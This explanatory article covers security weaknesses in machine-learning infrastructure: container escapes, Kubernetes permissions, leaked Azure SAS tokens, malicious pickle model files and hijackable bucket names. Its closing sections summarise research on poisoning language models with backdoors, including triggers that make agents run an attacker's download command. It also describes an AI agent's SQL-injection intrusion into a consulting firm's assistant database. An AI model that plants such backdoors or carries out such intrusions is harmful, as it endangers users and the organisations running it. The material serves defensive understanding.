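# Attacks on containers, orchestration and storage in machine-learning infrastructure

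## How training and serving jobs depend on containers, Kubernetes and cloud storage

Attacks on machine-learning infrastructure target the systems that train and run a model rather than its algorithm. The most important layers are containers, orchestration and cloud storage. Training and serving programs run in containers. A container is a program packaged with its files, which runs in isolation but shares the machine's operating-system kernel with other containers. An orchestrator, such as Kubernetes or Ray, decides which containers run on which machines. Cloud storage holds the training data and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An attacker who can write to any of these layers can steal, alter or stop a model.

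Companies share GPUs (graphics processors), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large language models, because they are expensive. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how providers run these models, describes models with tens to hundreds of billions of weights. They run on GPU clusters that interleave requests from thousands of customers. A provider that reserved whole GPUs for each service would leave much of its capacity idle. Each customer on shared infrastructure is called a tenant, and a large part of securing an AI platform is isolating tenants from one another.

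### How Linux isolates a container

The *Application Container Security Guide*, a 2017 draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. The virtualisation happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. Programs open files and send data by making requests to the kernel, called system calls.

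Linux isolates containers mainly with two kernel features, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces, which date from 2002, limit what a process can see. A process in its own namespaces has a private list of running processes, a private view of the file system and private network interfaces. Control groups, which were added to the kernel in 2008, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a process can use. To the kernel, a container is an ordinary process under both kinds of restriction. User namespaces, complete since 2013, let a process act as root, the administrator, inside the container while the host machine treats it as an account with few rights.

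Virtual machines are isolated at a lower level than containers. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, and an attacker inside any of them can probe the kernel's hundreds of system calls for a mistake. One exploitable mistake can be enough for a container escape, in which the attacker gains access to the machine that runs the container.

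The Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* calls containers a weaker boundary than virtual machines for this reason, and adds that containers also mount some file systems from the host. It recommends using Linux filters to limit which kernel operations a container can use, but concedes that it is hard to write one set of rules that suits every program in a shared cluster. For untrusted code, it suggests a sandbox, such as a separate virtual machine for each workload.

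### Images, registries and the parts of a cluster

A container starts from an image, a stored package with the program, its libraries and its settings. A registry is a server that stores images and sends them to the machines that run them. Job descriptions usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as `trainer:latest`. In many registries, anyone with write access can move the tag to a different image, so the same job description may start different code from one run to the next.

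*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes Kubernetes, which Google announced in 2014, as the leading orchestrator. Kubernetes manages a group of machines called a cluster, and each machine is a node. The smallest unit it runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address.

Administrators and programs manage the cluster through its control plane. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the control plane's API server receives their commands, and a database called etcd stores the cluster's state, including which pods should be running. The scheduler assigns each new pod to a node, and controllers correct any difference between the recorded state and the actual one. An agent on each node, called the kubelet, starts the pods assigned to that node and keeps them running. This makes the API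 server and etcd the most valuable targets in the cluster, because an attacker with unrestricted write access to either can add a pod to the recorded state, and the other components will start it.

By default, every pod in a cluster can send traffic to every other pod, and that traffic is unencrypted. Administrators can restrict it with network policies, but the Kubernetes developers warn that these have no effect unless the cluster's networking plugin supports them.

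### Service accounts, roles and secrets

A program in a pod needs an identity to make requests to the API server. Kubernetes provides one through a service account, a non-human account whose token (a signed credential) the kubelet places in the pod's files. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that a pod without an assigned account receives the default account, so it gets a token even if nobody requested one. Current versions of Kubernetes issue short-lived tokens and replace them automatically, whereas older versions issued tokens that never expired. The default account has almost no permissions, so the danger of a stolen token depends on which permissions an administrator has added to the account.

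Those rights usually come from role-based access control. An administrator writes a role, which is a list of permitted actions, and binds it to a person or a service account. Roles can apply to the whole cluster or to one Kubernetes namespace, a named compartment for pods and their settings. (The Linux namespaces described earlier are a separate mechanism that happens to have the same name.)

Kubernetes has an object type, called a Secret, for the passwords, keys and tokens that programs need. By default, etcd stores Secrets unencrypted, in a text encoding that anyone can reverse. The Kubernetes guidance on Secrets therefore recommends turning encryption on and allowing only administrators to access etcd.

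Encryption does not protect against a user who can start pods. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that permission to create pods in a namespace also gives access to the secrets and storage volumes there, and the rights of every service account in it. A user who is not allowed to read a password directly can therefore start a pod that reads it. This is a problem on AI platforms because people who train models routinely start pods.

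Other permissions also grant more access than their names suggest. Someone with "get" permission on a node's proxy, which sounds read-only, can run commands in every pod on that node, and those commands bypass the audit log. Permission to start privileged pods grants even more access. Kubernetes' *Security* describes such pods as able to bypass the usual isolation of containers, after which reaching the node takes few further steps.

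### Buckets and the identities that can open them

Training data and weights usually sit outside the cluster, in cloud object storage, which groups files into named buckets. Microsoft's Azure cloud calls these blob containers and keeps them inside storage accounts. Every read or write is a web request that the storage service checks against the bucket's rules. A bucket can therefore be secure without a firewall, but one wrong setting can open it to the whole internet.

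A request can pass the storage service's access check in several ways. The owner may have made the bucket public, so that anyone can read it or, in the worst case, write to it. The request may carry the credentials of an identity, such as a training job's role. It may also use a signed link, such as one containing an Azure SAS token, which grants its holder stated rights over stored files until it expires. The service checks the link's signature but not the identity of whoever uses it, so anyone who can read a public code repository can use a SAS token left there.

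Programs in a cluster need credentials to reach cloud storage. An engineer can save a long-lived storage key as a Kubernetes secret, but if the key leaks, it works from any computer. Alternatively, the cloud provider can be set up to trust a Kubernetes service account and accept its short-lived token as proof of identity, an arrangement the Kubernetes documentation describes for outside services. Whether a credential allows reading or writing matters as much as its type. An intruder with read access can copy a model, while one with write access can change what the next program loads, and that program may run in a cluster where the intruder has no account.

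### One fine-tuning job, from image to answer

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to draft replies to customers' letters. It fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion weights, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are 40,000 old letters with the replies staff wrote. The model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The insurer rents a Kubernetes cluster and keeps two cloud storage buckets, one for letters and one for models.

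1. An engineer sends the API server a job description that names an image, a number of GPUs and a service account. The scheduler finds a node with free GPUs, and the node pulls the image from the registry. Unless the insurer has added a check, the node runs whatever image the registry hands over under that name.

2. As the pod starts, the kubelet mounts its credentials: the service account's token and any secrets that the job description lists. The training program exchanges the token for temporary rights to read the letters and to read and write models.

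3. The program reads the original weights and the letters. It learns from whatever the files contain, and nobody is likely to reread 40,000 letters before each run.

4. Every hour the program writes a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which training can resume after a crash. The last checkpoint becomes the finished model.

5. A second pod, the serving container, loads that model file into a GPU. It runs under a different service account, which needs to read the model bucket and has no reason to write to it. Nothing in the file's name or place shows who wrote it last.

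6. A customer's letter arrives, the serving container computes a draft reply, and the insurer's website passes it on.

| Step | Who can write there | What a hostile write would change |
|---|---|---|
| Job submitted and image pulled | Anyone who may create pods; developers and build systems that may push images to the registry | The code, and through it the data, weights and answers; also the bill, if the attacker's own programs use the GPUs |
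| Credentials mounted | Cluster administrators; anyone who may edit secrets or service accounts in the namespace | The identity under which the job runs, and so which data it reads and where it sends the weights |
| Data and original weights read | Staff and programs that add letters; any identity or signed link with write access to the buckets; the publisher of the open model | The data or the starting weights, and later the answers |
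| Checkpoint written | The training job; any other identity or link with write access to the model bucket | The weights; deleted checkpoints also add to the bill, because training has to start again |
| Model file loaded | Everyone from the row above, up to the moment of loading | The weights and answers; in some file formats also the code that runs in the serving container |
| Answers returned | Whoever controls the serving container, its node or the website in front of it | The answers, without any change to the stored model; the bill, if outsiders send their own requests |

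An attacker needs some access to the cluster or the registry for the first two rows. For the next three, write access to a bucket is enough, and a leaked link can give that to someone with no access to the cluster.

Real pipelines follow much the same order. Bouras and colleagues built one with Kubeflow, a set of tools for machine learning on Kubernetes. A user uploads a dataset to a registry, and a temporary pod trains an image classifier on it. The pod stores the model on a persistent volume, a disk that outlives the pods attached to it, and a serving pod fetches the model from there. Bouras and colleagues consider a malicious insider who can deploy a pod and read that volume. The insider uses the model's weights to compute small changes to pictures of handwritten digits that make the classifier misread them, then uploads the altered pictures to the dataset registry.

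As a defence, the serving pod compares the model's accuracy with a baseline and triggers retraining when accuracy falls by more than 5%. The baseline is stored on the same volume as the model, so an insider who could write to the volume as well as read it could replace the model and lower the baseline together, which would prevent the check from triggering retraining.

### Customers' models as customers' code

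An AI platform often has to execute what its customers send it, whereas a photo-sharing site can treat uploads as data to store and display. A training job is a program that the customer wrote or chose. Even a customer who uploads only a finished model may be uploading code, because some model files contain it.

The best-known case is Python's pickle file format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file runs them in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a number, putting it in a list or attaching the list to a model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that scan model files for danger, distinguishes the instructions that carry risk. Some risky instructions import a function or class by name from the Python software on the machine. Others call it with arguments from the file, or alter existing objects.

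Legitimate model files in Python's *pickle* format contain instructions to find and call classes, because that is how pickle rebuilds complex objects. But pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so a file's author can make it run operating-system commands as it loads, before the model is used. The module's manual warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

In the insurer's case, someone who can write to the model bucket could then run code as well as corrupt the model's answers. Code in a pickle file runs inside the serving container, with that container's token, secrets and network access. If the container boundary also fails, the code runs on the node.

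Pickle remains common even though formats that store only data, such as Safetensors, exist. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. An earlier study, *PickleBall* (2025), found that 21% of the models it examined on the site came only as pickle. The 9.3% figure covers only newly created repositories and counts any use of pickle, even alongside a safer format, so the two figures do not show a decline. Exposure depends on downloads, and monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to a count cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026).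 A download does not mean that anyone loaded the pickle file, since many repositories offer the same weights in several formats.

GPUs add a second difficulty. Part of a GPU's driver, the software that operates the chip, runs in the node's kernel, and a container cannot include its own copy of that part. When a GPU container starts, software on the node therefore has to add the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to it, a step that an ordinary web server's container does not need. This software runs as root on the node while handling a container whose image a customer may have written. A mistake in it can give an attacker direct access to the node, however carefully the administrator has restricted the pod.

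NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* guidance recommends giving each worker node (here, a virtual machine) to only one tenant. Different tenants' virtual machines may still share a physical computer, which NVIDIA presents as a trade-off between full hardware use and isolation. Giving each tenant its own node limits what an attacker who escapes a container can find there, but it does not close off the rest of the cluster. All tenants still share the API server, and the Kubernetes developers warn that a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions to reach other nodes. Tenants can also share serving software, and Noor and colleagues list leaks of one customer's prompts to another among the risks of sharing memory between requests.

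### Exposure, demonstration and observed attack

Evidence about these weaknesses falls into three grades. An exposure is a weakness with no known misuse. In a demonstration, researchers showed what an attacker could do, usually on a test account or with the owner's consent. In an observed attack, criminals or spies used the weakness.

The insurer's model bucket could provide an example of all three. If a wrong setting lets anyone write to the bucket and nobody is known to have done so, that is an exposure. How reassuring the lack of known writes is depends on whether the insurer kept logs that would have recorded them. If a researcher replaces a test model with a harmless marked file and the serving container loads it, that is a demonstration. It shows that a file planted in the bucket can reach the container, but not how many criminals know this. If a thief copies the model or sends customers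 false replies, that is an observed attack, and the open questions are how long it lasted and what else the thief reached.

Security firms produce much of the evidence in the first two grades, and many of them sell products that protect against the flaws they report. Their technical findings can still be sound, and the affected company often confirms them by issuing a fix. Severity ratings from either party deserve more caution, because the firm has an incentive to exaggerate a flaw and the company to play it down.

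## Microsoft's exposed AI storage account, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, researchers at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a set of image-recognition models for others to build on. They put the code in a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer and the models in an Azure storage account. The repository's instructions gave an Azure link for downloading the models. The link contained a SAS token that gave access to the whole storage account, including private files unrelated to the models. Anyone with the link could also overwrite and delete files.

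### What the link opened

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private data besides the models. This included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and over 30,000 messages from 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Wiz told The Stack, a technology news site, that a small sample of the data contained credentials for Azure, Docker and Slack, as well as private keys for logging in to other machines. Fortune (2023) went further than Wiz and described all 38 terabytes as personal data. Wiz did not say how much of the total the backups made up.

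The first token appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, its expiry changed to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. Both companies published their accounts of the incident on 18 September.

### How a SAS token works

A SAS (shared access signature) token is the part of a storage link that follows the question mark. It states the holder's rights in readable fields and includes a signature that protects them from changes. Azure has three types of SAS token, and the researchers used an account SAS. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* lists its main fields:

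- The services field selects the kinds of storage that the link opens, such as files in blob containers or message queues.
- The resource types field sets the level at which the link works: the storage service, its containers or the individual files.
- The permissions field is a string of letters, such as `r` for read, `w` for write, `l` for list and `d` for delete.
- The start and expiry fields set the period in which the link works.
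- Optional fields restrict the link to certain internet addresses or to encrypted connections.

None of these fields specifies a particular container or file, so an account SAS that can read one file in blob storage can read all of them. With this type of token, the researchers could have limited the link to the models only by moving everything else to another account.

Whoever creates the token signs it with the account key, a secret that gives full access to the storage account:

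signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, fields))

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code, which serves as the signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly work out the right code for a different message. Base64 encoding represents the code in ordinary characters so that it fits in a web address. When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and carries out the request if the signatures match and the fields permit the action.

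If someone edits a link's permissions field from `sp=r` to `sp=rw` to gain write access, Azure rejects the request because the signature no longer matches the text. Editing the expiry date fails for the same reason. Someone with access to the account key must therefore have signed a new token to make the October 2021 change, and that person could have narrowed the token's rights at the same time.

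### Why the token was hard to list and revoke

Azure keeps no list of account SAS tokens. When a user creates one in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature on the user's computer. Wiz points out that Azure does not record this as an event, so an administrator cannot see how many tokens exist or who holds them. The storage account can look private while a link to it is circulating. Logs can show that somebody has used a token, but they miss tokens that nobody has used yet. The owner also has to turn on logging for each account and pay for it.

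This also helps intruders who briefly hold an account key, because they can sign a long-lived token and keep their access after they lose the key. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers were already doing this.

Azure has no command for revoking a single account SAS. The owner has to replace the account key, which also disables every other token signed with that key. A service SAS, which covers only one kind of storage, is easier to manage. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, the owner can change or withdraw a service SAS's access through a stored access policy, which an account SAS cannot use. In its public statement on the incident, Microsoft (2023) wrote that SAS supports revocation at the container level without changing keys. That is true of a service SAS, but it would not have helped here because the link used an account SAS.

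Microsoft regularly rescans all its public repositories, and the scanner had detected this link, but the company's process wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause of the error but has not described that cause. One possible reason is that the researchers had published the link on purpose, so a token in a public repository did not look like a leak. However, the token's fields showed two warning signs, permission to overwrite files and an expiry date 28 years away. The SAS detection in GitHub's scanning service had previously looked for links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft has since extended it to flag excessive permissions and lifetimes.

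### What write access added

The link's write permission put people who downloaded the models at risk. A read-only link would still have endangered Microsoft and its employees, because strangers could have copied the passwords and messages, but it would not have harmed people who downloaded the models, which were public anyway.

In Azure, the "create" permission lets someone add a file but not overwrite an existing one, while "write" allows both. Wiz found that the token granted "full control", so a stranger could have replaced any model in the account.

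People had good reason to download these models. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to resist small changes to a picture that would fool an ordinary model (*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, 2020). They found that these models were also better starting points for other tasks. In one test, they kept a trained model fixed and taught only a new final layer to classify the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The robust models reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for standard ones. Resistance to altered pictures does not protect against someone replacing the model file.

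To exploit the link, an attacker could have downloaded a model, added code to the file and uploaded it again under the same name. The GitHub repository would not have changed, and anyone who then followed its instructions would have received the altered file from a genuine Microsoft storage account. Wiz identified the files as pickle-based, so the attacker's code would have run when the user's program loaded the model.

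On a researcher's laptop, the code could then have read personal files and saved passwords. In a training pod, it would have had access to the pod's credentials. If the attacker had left the weights unchanged, the model would have performed as well as the paper reported, so the user would have had little reason to suspect the model.

An attacker could also have altered the weights without adding any code, and a scanner that looks for dangerous instructions would not have detected the change. *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, the Microsoft blog post that announced the models, describes two ways of building on them. Users who train only a new last layer would have kept almost all of the altered weights. Retraining every layer might weaken a planted flaw but would not be certain to remove it.

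Revoking a link stops new access but does not undo what people have already done with it. If the link allowed reading, the owner has to assume that outsiders hold copies and replace every password and key in the files. If it also allowed writing, the owner has to compare each file with a trusted copy and warn anyone who may have loaded an altered version. Versioned storage and signed files make the comparison easier. A short expiry protects less against writing than against reading. An hour is too short to copy 38 terabytes over most connections but long enough to replace one model, and the replacement stays in place after the link expires.

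Overly permissive SAS tokens are also a problem outside AI projects. *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes how such tokens could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance program for Windows.

### Microsoft's statement and Wiz's findings

Neither company reported that anyone had altered a model. When TechTarget asked whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data, a Microsoft spokesperson replied, "Our investigation did not identify any other unintended access" (*Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*). How much the investigation could have detected depends on the logs. Azure keeps summary figures on storage activity for 93 days by default, but links to the account had been public for almost three years. Microsoft did not say in its statement whether it had more detailed logs or how far back they went.

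Wiz showed that an outsider could read data in the account. It did not report testing the write permission, so the danger to people who downloaded the models was possible but not demonstrated.

Microsoft said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It described the exposed information as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. This is compatible with Wiz's count of 359 employees, since each of the two would have written to many people.

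Microsoft's claim about internal services is harder to reconcile with the passwords and keys that Wiz found, which the company did not mention in its statement. Both accounts could be right if those credentials had stopped working, for example when the two employees left, but Microsoft did not offer that explanation. Its assurance about customer data concerns what outsiders could read. Microsoft did not address the possibility that outsiders had altered a model, which would have put the people who downloaded it at risk.

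The companies also disagreed about the cause. Microsoft blamed an employee's overly permissive token and said that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability. Wiz blamed the practice of sharing data through account SAS tokens, because Azure gives administrators so little control over them. Wiz sells tools that find such tokens and promotes them in the same report, but Microsoft's documentation supports Wiz's main technical points. The Stack quotes Microsoft's guidance that owners cannot audit the creation of SAS tokens, and Microsoft's reference page confirms that the account SAS does not support stored access policies. This design made the researchers' mistake easy to miss.

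### How the link should have been scoped

Microsoft now recommends a third type of token, the user delegation SAS, for any application that needs SAS. The token's creator signs it with a temporary key obtained through an account in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*. The table compares the GitHub link with a narrower link that uses this type of token.

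| Field | Link on GitHub | Safer link to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole storage account | One file (`sr=b`) |
| Permissions | Full control, including overwriting and deleting | Read only (`sp=r`) |
| Expiry | 6 October 2051 | One hour after the start time |
| Signing key | The account key | A user delegation key, tied to one Entra identity and valid for at most seven days |

The safer link should also state a start time and accept only HTTPS, because the default also allows unencrypted connections. Restricting it to certain IP addresses would be little use for a public download, since users could be anywhere.

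A mistake in the permissions field does less damage with a user delegation SAS, because Azure grants only the rights that appear in both the token and its creator's own role. If the creator's identity can only read files, the link cannot overwrite a model even if someone adds write permission (`w`) before signing it. The owner can also revoke the temporary key without replacing the account key, although the change may take time to reach every part of Azure.

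A link in a research repository needs to work for years, but a user delegation SAS lasts seven days at most. A small web service could issue a fresh link for each download, but the researchers would have to keep it running. Wiz suggests sharing files outside an organisation through a service SAS with a stored access policy, from a separate storage account that contains nothing private. A read-only link to such an account could have stayed on GitHub without exposing the backups or letting strangers change the models.

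On 7 July 2023, the day the token on GitHub was replaced, an account in the name of Hadi Salman, the paper's first author, also uploaded the models to Hugging Face. The upload history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) shows that the models were still in the `.ckpt` file format. Readers no longer needed a link with write access to the storage account to download them, but they still had to trust whoever could change the files on Hugging Face.

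In its 2023 statement, Microsoft advised customers to give each link only the rights it needs, limit its lifetime to an hour or less and plan for revocation. Microsoft now also recommends turning off authorisation by account key and disabling anonymous access to storage. Owners can set a maximum lifetime for SAS tokens, as Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* explains. If they choose the "Block" action, Azure refuses tokens that exceed the limit. Under the default action, "Log", a token valid until 2051 would still work, and Azure would record the violation only if the owner had turned on logging.

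## Open databases, predictable bucket names and poisoned training data

The Microsoft link contained a credential, though one that granted far too much access. In January 2025, Wiz found a database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's at lower cost. Wiz searched the company's public web addresses and found about 30 subdomains. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation. Some also accepted connections on unusual network ports, which led Wiz within minutes of starting to a database running ClickHouse, open-source software that companies often use to store and search logs.

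One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys (the passwords that programs use to call a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. One conversation can produce many entries, and Wiz did not say how many users they concerned.

Anyone could run queries through the database's web page without logging in. Wiz described this as full control over database operations, which would include changing and deleting records. Under some settings, a query could also have read passwords and other files from the server. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, so it did not demonstrate this wider access. Altering the logs would not have changed R1's answers, but it could have hidden an intruder's tracks. An intruder could have done more harm with the keys, depending on which systems accepted them.

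Wiz reported the database to DeepSeek, which "promptly secured" it, but Wiz did not say how many hours this took. The oldest log entry dates from 6 January, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, shortly before Fortune (2025) covered them. Neither date shows when the database first became reachable. Wiz reported no misuse, so this counts as an exposure, although an outside researcher would have had little chance of detecting earlier visitors.

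### Chat records exposed in 2026

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app from Codeway, passes users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that, by an independent researcher's count, the app had exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* gives examples including requests for help with suicide and with making drugs.

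The cause was a wrong setting in Firebase, a Google platform where many apps store their data. The researcher alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly corrected the setting in all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The researcher then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103. The messages leaked from the app's own database, so better security at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini service would not have protected them.

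Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a demonstration on 28 February 2026 in which the security company CodeWall aimed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent found 22 entry points that required no login, then used an SQL injection flaw, which lets text from a user run as a database command. In under two hours it had read and write access to the live database, which held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, though it may have copied far fewer. An intruder with write access to such a database can falsify stored conversations and, if the assistant's standing instructions are also stored there, change its answers without altering the model.

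### Buckets that an outsider could register first

A bucket can be unsafe before its owner creates it if an attacker can predict its name. In S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), bucket names have traditionally been unique across all customers. Several AWS services created buckets automatically, often without the customer noticing, and named them using a fixed pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could register a customer's bucket name first.

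Researchers at Aqua Security, a company that sells cloud security software, found this weakness in six AWS services in February 2024. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* includes a case from machine learning, SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without writing code. Its bucket name consisted of the word "sagemaker", the region (the part of the world where the data centre is) and the customer's 12-digit account number. For account 123456789012 in London, that gives `sagemaker-eu-west-2-123456789012`. The attack had four steps:

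1. The attacker creates a bucket with that name in a region where the customer has not yet used the service, and gives the customer permission to read and write there.
2. The customer opens Canvas in that region for the first time. The service finds that the bucket exists and uses it.
3. The customer imports training data, which goes to the attacker's bucket. The attacker can read it and change it.
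4. Canvas reads the data back and trains a model on it.

The service checked whether the bucket existed but not whether it belonged to the customer. The customer had made no mistake and would have seen nothing unusual.

An attacker could also have run code in a customer's account through Glue, which prepares data for analysis and kept its scripts in such a bucket. CloudFormation sets up cloud resources from a template, and an attacker who altered the template could have created an administrator for themselves if the customer's own user had enough rights. CloudFormation's bucket names contained a random 12-character code that Aqua could not calculate. But each customer's code was the same in every region, and Aqua found many of these codes in public software repositories.

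Aqua wrote that the flaws could have affected any organisation that had ever used the services, but the attacker had to register the bucket name first and then wait for the customer to start using the service in a new region. An attacker could improve the odds by registering the name in every AWS region the customer had not yet used, up to 33 at the time. AWS told SC Media that it had fixed the issue and that customers did not need to do anything. It told Aqua that it was still checking for earlier misuse and would contact any affected customers.

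AWS confirmed the SageMaker fix on 25 March 2024, less than six weeks after Aqua's report, and confirmed the last of the other fixes in June. If the expected bucket name already exists, the repaired services now add a random or sequential number to it or ask the customer to choose a different one. CodeStar, one of the six services, was about to close, so it stopped accepting new projects instead.

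Customers can also add a condition to an AWS role that limits it to buckets owned by a specified account. The role that AWS created for EMR, a data-processing service, already had this condition, and it blocked Aqua's attack. Users who responded to the resulting error by choosing a broader role would have removed the protection.

### The same flaw at Google, and a change to the naming system

Google's machine-learning platform, Vertex AI, had the same weakness two years later. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed on 20 February 2026 that predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments had allowed outsiders to steal or poison models and to run code in another customer's environment. Google had already fixed the flaw. Thirteen days later, the security firm Palo Alto Networks reported the same weakness in the code that uploads finished models.

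*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that replaced the customer's model. The upload software built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region, and it too checked only whether the bucket existed. The uploaded model then sat in the attacker's bucket for about 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it. That was too short for a person to swap the file, but an automatic function reacted in about 0.8 seconds. The substitute was a pickle-based file, so its code ran in the serving container when the customer deployed the model and could send out the container's credentials. The attack failed if the customer had named a bucket explicitly or already owned the default one.

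Google gave the report its highest severity rating and completed the fix on 15 April 2026 by making the software verify who owns the bucket. The faulty check was in a library that customers install themselves, so they had to update it to version 1.148.0 or later. Palo Alto Networks told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no attacks using the flaw.

Fixing services one by one leaves the shared pool of bucket names in place. In March 2026, AWS added a way to reserve names for one account. According to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*, these names end with the account number, the region and the letters "an", and AWS rejects any other account that tries to use that ending. Another account therefore can't claim such a name, even if it can predict it. A company can also forbid its staff to create any other kind of bucket.

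However, customers have to choose this option, and they cannot rename existing buckets into the reserved space. AWS also warns that the name of a deleted bucket returns to the shared pool, where another account can claim it. A training script that still refers to the deleted bucket could then load a stranger's files. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* therefore tells developers not to rely on naming conventions for security checks.

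### How many documents an attacker has to change

The Canvas flaw would have let an outsider alter training data. How useful that is to an attacker depends on how much of the data they have to alter. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.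 The largest was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. Three runs of every combination produced 72 models.

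The researchers measured the effect by giving each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the larger ones.

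The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs that taught a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, although it varied the clean data only fourfold. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, whether a run acquired the backdoor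 was a matter of chance, and the usual measure of training progress did not indicate the outcome.

Adding more genuine letters therefore does little to protect a company like the insurer in the earlier example against a fixed number of false ones.

### Where the 250-document result stops

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The results do not establish 250 as a general threshold for more complex behaviours or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

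In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined post-training with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents, some of which looked like ordinary technical notes, linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

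When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user might type without the attacker's involvement. With that trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It behaved normally on ordinary prompts, and its scores on standard tests did not drop.

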